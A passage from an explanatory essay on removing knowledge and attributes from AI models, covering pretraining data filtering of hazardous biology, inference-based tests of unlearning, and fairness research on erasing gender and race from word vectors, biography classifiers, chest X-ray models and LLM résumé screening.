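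Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company, have tested a successor to this method in larger models, as described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Separate groups of extra neurons learn from text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and the developer can delete any group while keeping the others. At every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic reports no harm to general performance but gives no separate result for subjects closely related to virology, which Shilov and colleagues' findings suggest we should check.

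### How clean is a reference model?

A reference model depends on who labelled the data and what they put in place of the removed text, so it isn't a fixed standard. In a test on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The blocked terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so the strong filter would discard an ordinary explanation of how a vaccine works if the explanation used both. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed an article about a basketball tournament interrupted by COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic.

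Most of this excess seems to have been unnecessary. The light filter removed about a ninth as many documents from the main data as the strong one, yet it achieved about 60% of the reduction in hazardous accuracy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reduces the excess by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. This did less harm to the wanted abilities than discarding whole documents, for the same reduction in the unwanted one. Part of any loss in a model trained with a document filter therefore comes from discarding harmless passages.

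Documents that the filter misses have the opposite effect. They leave the model with some of the hazardous knowledge, which makes the removal look less damaging than it is. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filtered model would have learned from all of it. After masking, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens.

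A classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters real data. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they used it to double-check the documents a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the test documents differed too much from real training data.

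Replacement text also makes the filtered model look better. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated some of their data. For the weak filter, they replaced the text removed from the final training stage with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Many of these were probably about harmless biology. The weak filter's good MMLU score may therefore depend on this extra biology text, and a developer who had already used all the available biology text might get a lower score.

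The remaining problem is that the models were small. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored only 43% on the hazardous multiple-choice questions, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and Chen and colleagues' model had even less. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to test on WMDP. We can't tell from these experiments whether a more capable model would reconstruct more of what it never read, which would make filtering less effective, or do better in virology with less text.

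### Facts that follow from other facts

A reference model can also retain unwanted knowledge even if the filter makes no errors. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the harmless example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Anyone who asks about those two facts can work out that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

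They therefore define forgetting by what can be inferred. Let e be the fact to forget and G the collection of facts that the model still accepts, together with its confidence in each. A judge rates how strongly G supports e, written f(G, e). The model has forgotten e to level γ if

f(G, e) ≤ γ.

The usual test, which only asks the model about e itself, is the special case in which G contains nothing but e.

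Nobody can list everything a language model knows, so Wei and colleagues search near the fact in question:

1. They take possible related facts from a public database such as Wikidata, starting with those about Mount Fuji.
2. They ask the model whether each is true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options, and correct the resulting probabilities for over- or underconfidence.
3. They keep a fact if "yes" is the most probable answer and the uncertainty over the three options is at most 1 bit. This guarantees that the model gives "yes" a probability of at least 50%.
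4. They repeat the search from the things those facts mention, up to a fixed number of steps.
5. A stronger language model then judges whether the forgotten fact follows from the collection. They check its verdicts against those of human experts.

They found that related facts often supported a fact that had seemed forgotten, so the usual tests overestimate unlearning. Even facts the model held with low confidence could make a substantial difference.

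Several weak clues can together make a forgotten fact much easier to guess. Wei and colleagues mention a model that must forget who runs a company. Suppose the company has 20 executives, so a blind guess is right 5% of the time. The model still retains three clues about one of them, who oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs major decisions. If each clue is three times as likely for the chief executive as for any other executive, and the clues are independent, the odds that this person is the chief executive rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a 59% chance. Any one of the clues alone would raise the chance to only about 14%.

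The judge may make forgetting look less effective than it is. It probably knows that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so it could be convinced by a weak argument for that conclusion. Human experts have the same problem. The test also measures what a clever questioner could infer from the model's answers, even though the model itself may never put the facts together. But the test can overstate forgetting too, because it will miss any route through facts that the database doesn't contain.

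### Removing a fact or removing a capability

These results imply that making a model behave as if it had never read a text is a different goal from making it unable to work out what the text says. A model trained without the sentence "Mount Fuji is a volcano" would still be able to work out that fact from others. To prevent this, the model would also have to lose at least one fact from every chain of reasoning that leads to the conclusion. It could lose details about Mount Fuji, such as its crater and past eruptions, or the general rule that eruptions come from volcanoes. Losing the rule breaks many chains at once, but it also damages knowledge of every other volcano. No choice of model or algorithm avoids this loss, because it follows from how the facts are connected.

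A model can therefore lose direct recall of a single fact with little other loss, but removing its ability to work that fact out may require removing some of its knowledge of the surrounding subject. Anthropic similarly notes that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including its own and filtering, to separate cleanly.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, reports that a filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. Filtering had removed facts, but the model could still understand a technical text about them and apply what it read. Removing that ability too would make the model worse at reading biology.

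But a capability can also be easier to remove than this suggests, because it usually requires many pieces of knowledge together. Someone who understands how safes work still can't open one without the combination. If a dangerous procedure depends on a detail that doesn't follow from general science and appears in few documents, removing that detail is enough, and the general science can stay. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked for them because hazardous biology requires precise knowledge from a small share of the training text. They expect filtering to be much less effective against tendencies such as writing abusive language, which don't require such knowledge.

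WMDP doesn't measure how many dangerous capabilities depend on such a detail. It scores each question separately, so losing one indispensable fact lowers a model's score as much as losing one trivial fact. To find out, experts would have to identify which facts each capability requires and which of those can be deduced from ordinary textbooks. Removing the deducible facts would necessarily damage the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

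## Is a correlation in the data also one in the world?

Experiments on erasure usually draw a model's training and test examples from the same dataset. If gender and profession are more closely correlated in that dataset than in the world, a model can gain accuracy by using gender, but the gain won't carry over to people outside the dataset. Removing that gain does no harm, even though test accuracy falls. Fairness researchers have studied this problem for about a decade because they often suspect that their data reflect prejudice or careless sampling as well as the facts.

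### Gender in word vectors

Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent words according to the other words they appear with. As Ravfogel and colleagues recount, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from such vectors in 2016. They took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main directions of those differences, and removed them from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as the names of professions. They also moved the neutral words until each was equally far from male and female words.

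In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that this method mostly hid the gender association. Stereotypically male words still clustered together, as did stereotypically female ones. "Nurse" could be equally far from "he" and "she" and still be close to "receptionist", so the association could be recovered from its neighbours.

INLP did better because it learns its directions from data. After Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten hand-picked directions, a linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after they deleted ten directions chosen by INLP. After 35 rounds of INLP, a clustering algorithm no longer separated the male words from the female ones. But the hundred nearest neighbours of a profession still largely reflected its old stereotype, and the correlation between the two fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

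Some of the association that remained after the erasure may have nothing to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" will stay close to other scientific words, many of which leaned male before the erasure, because chemists are scientists. Deleting that link would damage the word's meaning.

They also compared the vectors with people's judgements of how similar two words are, a standard that doesn't come from the text used to build the vectors. The correlation with those judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP. Gender had apparently influenced the distances between words more than people think it should, although deleting other prominent directions might also have raised the correlation.

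### What the biographies lost

Many of these experiments use Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web for a 2019 study. Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 of the biographies. The table compares their results with those from *LEACE*. The gap is again the average difference between women and men in the same profession. The last column gives the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

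| Representation and eraser | Profession accuracy | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, INLP | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText word vectors, INLP | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT, INLP | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
| BERT, LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 | 0.867 → 0.392 |

INLP reduced accuracy on BERT more than LEACE did, probably because it removed 300 directions and LEACE removed only one. *Shielded Representations* (2023), which introduced a competing eraser, suggests the same explanation. But the extra damage may have come with a more lasting reduction in the gap. INLP's procedure refits the classifier after erasure, and its gap still ended at 0.095, whereas refitting after LEACE brought back much of the gap. In each round, INLP looked for gender among people of a single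 profession, so its objective was closer to separation.

The lost accuracy may reflect lost information about professions, or the classifier may have been using gender as a stand-in for profession. When the rest of a biography fits both "nurse" and "surgeon", a classifier can predict "nurse" if the text contains "she". This prediction is usually right on other biographies from the same collection, so it raises accuracy, but the classifier will mislabel female surgeons and male nurses.

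The last column suggests that the classifiers did use gender in this way. Before erasure, they recognised women better than men mainly in professions with many women, and erasure weakened that pattern. In the word-count classifier, the words whose weights changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", which indicate a person's job only through their link to gender. That classifier even became more accurate after erasure. An eraser can't add information, so the original classifier had probably fitted accidental patterns in its training data.

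Deleting the obvious words isn't enough to remove the stand-in. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the correlation in the last column was still 0.71 for word vectors.

A test set with as many women as men in every profession would separate the two kinds of loss. Gender would give no clue to profession in that set, so any drop in accuracy after erasure would have to come from something other than losing that clue. Both experiments measured accuracy on biographies with the collection's own proportions of women and men, so we can't separate their losses this way.

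Ravfogel and colleagues came closer with tweets, because they set the correlation themselves, as Akbari and colleagues later did. As the share of happy tweets written in African-American English rose from 50% to 80%, accuracy at recognising happy tweets before erasure rose from 76% to 84%. The mood of the tweets was no easier to read, so the extra 8 points came from race. INLP then cut accuracy to 67%, removing those 8 points and another 9. Part of the further loss may come from the goal of hiding race, because by Zhao and Gordon's bound, a representation fully independent of race allows at most 70% accuracy on data this skewed.

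### How a collection acquires a correlation

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, distinguish two ways data can mislead. *Selection bias* arises when the people in a dataset aren't representative, so that a group and a label occur together more or less often than they do in the population. *Label bias* arises when a person's group influences their label. If the labels are a company's past hiring decisions, for example, they record whom managers chose, which may differ from who was qualified. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. A model trained on those callbacks would learn to associate White-sounding names with getting a callback.

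One dataset can have both problems. Wick and colleagues note that COMPAS covers people from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so the data depend on how the police worked there at the time. Its reoffending label also misses any crime that nobody detected.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) add a third possibility in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* The labels may be right, but the features may describe one group less accurately. If an exam measures ability well in one group and badly in another, qualified and unqualified people in the second group will look more alike, and no classifier can tell them apart as accurately as in the first.

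### One eraser, two test sets

A small example shows how the choice of test data can reverse the apparent effect of erasure. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and half of each group is qualified. But because of how the firm kept its files, 80% of the men and 20% of the women in its records are qualified. A model represents each applicant by two numbers, (t, g), where t is +1 if the applicant passed a skills test and −1 otherwise, and g is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The skills test correctly classifies 70% of applicants, whatever their gender.

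A classifier fitted to the records is most accurate when it ignores the skills test. In these records, even a man who failed the test has a 63% chance of being qualified, while a woman who passed has only a 37% chance. The classifier therefore accepts every man and rejects every woman, and it is right 80% of the time.

In the records, the average of t is 0.24 for men and −0.24 for women. LEACE turns each representation into (t − 0.24g, 0), whose first coordinate is positive for everyone who passed the skills test and negative for everyone who failed. A refitted linear classifier now classifies people by their skills test result.

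| Test set | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's records | 80% | 70% |
| Applicants, half of each gender qualified | 50% | 70% |

The same edit lowers accuracy by 10 points on the records and raises it by 20 on the applicants. Erasure can improve accuracy on the applicants even if there is some real difference between the groups. If a share s of male applicants and 1 − s of female applicants were qualified, the original classifier would be right for a share s of all applicants and the erased one for 70%, so erasure would help whenever s was below 70%. If the records were accurate and s really was 80%, erasure would make the firm's decisions worse.

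### When removing a correlation improves accuracy

Wick and colleagues tested this idea by simulation, because real datasets rarely include the labels that an unbiased process would have produced. In one experiment they treated the COMPAS labels as true, selected records so that both groups reoffended equally often, and then corrupted the labels to disadvantage one group. They trained several classifiers on the corrupted labels. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

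The result depends on the assumption that the groups are alike. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference between the groups, enforcing fairness at first lowered accuracy even on the true labels. It raised accuracy only once they had corrupted the labels heavily.

*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in SchoolPerformance, a real dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. The methods that seemed to lose the least accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Ranking erasers by how much accuracy they keep on biased data could therefore put the wrong eraser first.

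In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked which kind of fairness requirement helps a learning algorithm recover the correct rule. In their model, the records of group A are accurate, but some qualified members of group B are missing or labelled unqualified. The two groups are actually equally qualified, and the best possible rule is equally accurate for both. If the bias in the records is severe enough, the algorithm makes the fewest errors on those records by rejecting everyone in B.

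*Equal opportunity* prevents this. It requires the rule to accept the same share of qualified people in both groups, so rejecting all of B would mean rejecting all of A, which would produce many errors on the records. Blum and Stangl prove that the best rule on the records under this requirement is also the best rule for the true population if B isn't too large and the labels aren't too noisy. For example, it is enough that B makes up at most a third of the people and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of them.

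Separation requires both equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates. The other target for erasers, independence, implies *demographic parity*, which requires the rule to accept the same share of each group. Suppose half of group A and half of group B are qualified, but the records omit half of the qualified members of B. Only a third of the recorded members of B are then qualified. The correct rule would accept half of the recorded members of A and a third of those of B. This violates parity, so an algorithm that enforces parity can't return the correct rule.

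When the records mislabel qualified members of B as unqualified, the correct rule still accepts them. It therefore appears to have a higher false-positive rate in B, and full separation rules it out. Blum and Stangl write that parity fails here too, but I don't think this follows from their model. Changing labels doesn't change the people, so the correct rule still accepts half of each group. Parity should therefore work as long as B is the smaller group and the best rule makes few errors. So if the groups are truly alike, separation is the better target when people are missing from the data, and independence is better when labels are wrong.

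In simulations by Wick and colleagues, a fairness penalty that enforced parity worked well against label bias. When they added selection bias, the penalty overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, unless they computed it on a separate, representative sample without labels. By contrast, *How to be fair?* (2024) found that reweighing, which gives more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and label, corrected selection bias but not label bias.

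Dutta and colleagues prove more generally that for any fair classifier that is less accurate than it could be on the given data, there are ideal distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. So a measured trade-off doesn't have to reflect the world. But they prove only that such distributions exist, and the real population may look nothing like them. As a more practical remedy, they suggest collecting additional features that describe the disadvantaged group better.

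### When the attribute carries real information

In medicine, the assumption that groups are alike is often false. Breast cancer is common in women and rare in men, and many other diseases depend on age or sex. Even a representation that contains only medical findings will therefore reveal something about the patient's group, and the group cannot be hidden completely without removing some of the findings.

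*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that removing demographic information can create new bias. The researchers trained models on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, after discarding half of the women who had the disease in question so that its base rate differed more between the sexes. They then tried to remove information about sex from the models' representations, aiming for either independence or separation.

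The table's third column is the AUROC of the best probe for sex. The fourth measures how much error rates differ between women and men. The last measures how much the gap between average predicted risk and actual disease frequency differs between the two groups, so 0.10 means a difference of ten percentage points.

| Disease and target | Diagnosis, AUROC | Sex, AUROC | Difference in error rates | Difference in calibration |
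|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, no removal | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, independence | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, separation | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, no removal | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, independence | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, separation | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

AUROC for the diagnoses barely fell, and the error rates of women and men became more alike under both targets. But calibration got worse. After removal, a predicted risk of 30% no longer meant the same actual risk for women and men, which matters if a doctor uses one treatment threshold for both.

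Results on tabular data give stronger reasons for caution. On Dutch census records, enforcing independence lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and increased the difference in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.31. Enforcing separation lowered the AUROC only to 0.89 and reduced the difference to 0.03. None of the methods hid group membership completely, so these experiments understate the damage that doing so would cause.

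Parikh and colleagues also show that separation is more robust than independence when the base rates in the data are wrong. If patients with a disease look the same in two populations and only its frequency changes, a representation that satisfies separation in one also satisfies it in the other. Independence doesn't transfer this way because it depends on the proportions of ill and healthy patients in each group. In their test, models trained on data with equal base rates lost independence as the researchers made the rates less equal, while the difference in error rates under separation stayed small.

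If one group tends to see a doctor later, its patients may be more seriously ill when they receive the same diagnosis. Separation hides this difference in severity because it makes the groups look identical within the diagnosis.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) report a more favourable result from the same collection. They used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from representations of 44,622 X-rays, then trained small neural networks to detect disease. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a network classifies ill patients as healthy. With BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, the rate was 0.167 higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 0.054 higher after. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 0.136 to 0.101. Erasure lowered AUROC by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

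The other groups didn't benefit as clearly. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from slightly less underdiagnosis than the largest group to slightly more. The difference between Black and White patients shrank from 0.095 to 0.044, but Askari and Golnari treat that change as uncertain. A neural network could still detect sex almost perfectly in the erased RAD-DINO representations, with an AUROC of 0.994, so the small loss in performance is the effect of linear erasure only. A smaller difference doesn't prove that the model recognised more ill young patients, because the difference also shrinks when the model misses more patients in the largest group.

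In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) instead changed the training to discourage the network from linking disease features with demographics. They report fairer results across eight combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. Their 34,809 test images also came from CheXpert, so we can't tell from this result whether the links they weakened exist at other hospitals.

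### Language models that screen applicants

Misuse of an attribute such as race is easier to test for in a model that screens job applicants, because researchers can change the name on a résumé and leave the rest alone. The two versions describe equally qualified people, so a real-world correlation between race and qualifications can't justify a different decision.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran such paired tests on fourteen language models, with more than 24,000 job postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant difference or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that, across 29 models, hiring decisions favoured women and Black candidates and penalised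 disabled ones. It attributes these effects to the training that makes models follow instructions and human preferences. That training also changed how the models represent these groups internally.

These results are hard to explain if the bias simply copies past hiring. Developers probably introduced part of it during later training, so an eraser fitted to one model may be wrong for its successor. For example, an eraser that assumes a preference for White applicants could make a newer model's bias worse.

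Erasing a concept may also affect judgements that employers want a model to make. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction in language models that represents expertise and found that applicants' scores along it varied with the race and gender implied by their names. Moving the models' activations along this direction changed how many of 111 candidates the models would hire for an IT job. Erasing the whole direction would probably reduce the bias, but it might also make the models worse at recognising expertise.

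*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) did remove gender information, and reports a benefit without that cost. The researchers trained a tool to score résumés on gender-biased scores, then used an explanation method to find the words that influenced it most. After they removed gendered words from the biographies, the top 500 candidates included about as many men as women, and more of the suitable candidates. We would expect this if biased labels had taught the tool to use gender. The result doesn't show how removal would affect a screening model trained on accurate labels.

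### What a different test set can establish

A balanced test set contains every combination of group and label equally often, or weights the examples to the same effect. If a model's accuracy falls sharply when we switch to one, the model was probably using the group as a stand-in for the label. If erasure improves accuracy on the balanced set, it has removed more misleading influence than useful information. If erasure still lowers accuracy, we should look for entanglement or a flaw in the method.

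But balancing the test set doesn't remove the correlation from the world. A hospital that sees a disease mostly in older patients will make more mistakes if it chooses its model by accuracy on data where the disease is equally common at every age.

Balancing the data also can't correct wrong labels. Suppose half of all women are qualified, but recruiters wrongly recorded 60% of the qualified ones as unqualified. Of every 100 women, they recorded 20 as qualified and 80 as unqualified, but 30 of those 80 are qualified. However we balance the records, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong about 37.5% of the women recorded as unqualified. An eraser that helps the model recognise the qualified women among them will therefore appear to make it less accurate.

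An external test set comes from a different place or time, so it can show that a correlation held only in the original dataset. Askari and Golnari's second dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health, had a different pattern of underdiagnosis from CheXpert's, and they chose not to combine the two. The difference could come from the patients, the labels or the way each hospital takes X-rays, and comparing the datasets isn't enough to determine which.

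Agreement between two collections is also weak evidence that a correlation is justified, because two firms may have shared a prejudice that shows up in both sets of records. Even a correlation that holds at every hospital may not help with the task. Chest tubes, for example, don't help in finding untreated collapsed lungs.

To detect biased labels, we need a second measurement that doesn't depend on the first decision. A hospital could check a sample of X-ray diagnoses against later scans. A firm would have to hire some applicants it would normally reject and see how well they do the job.
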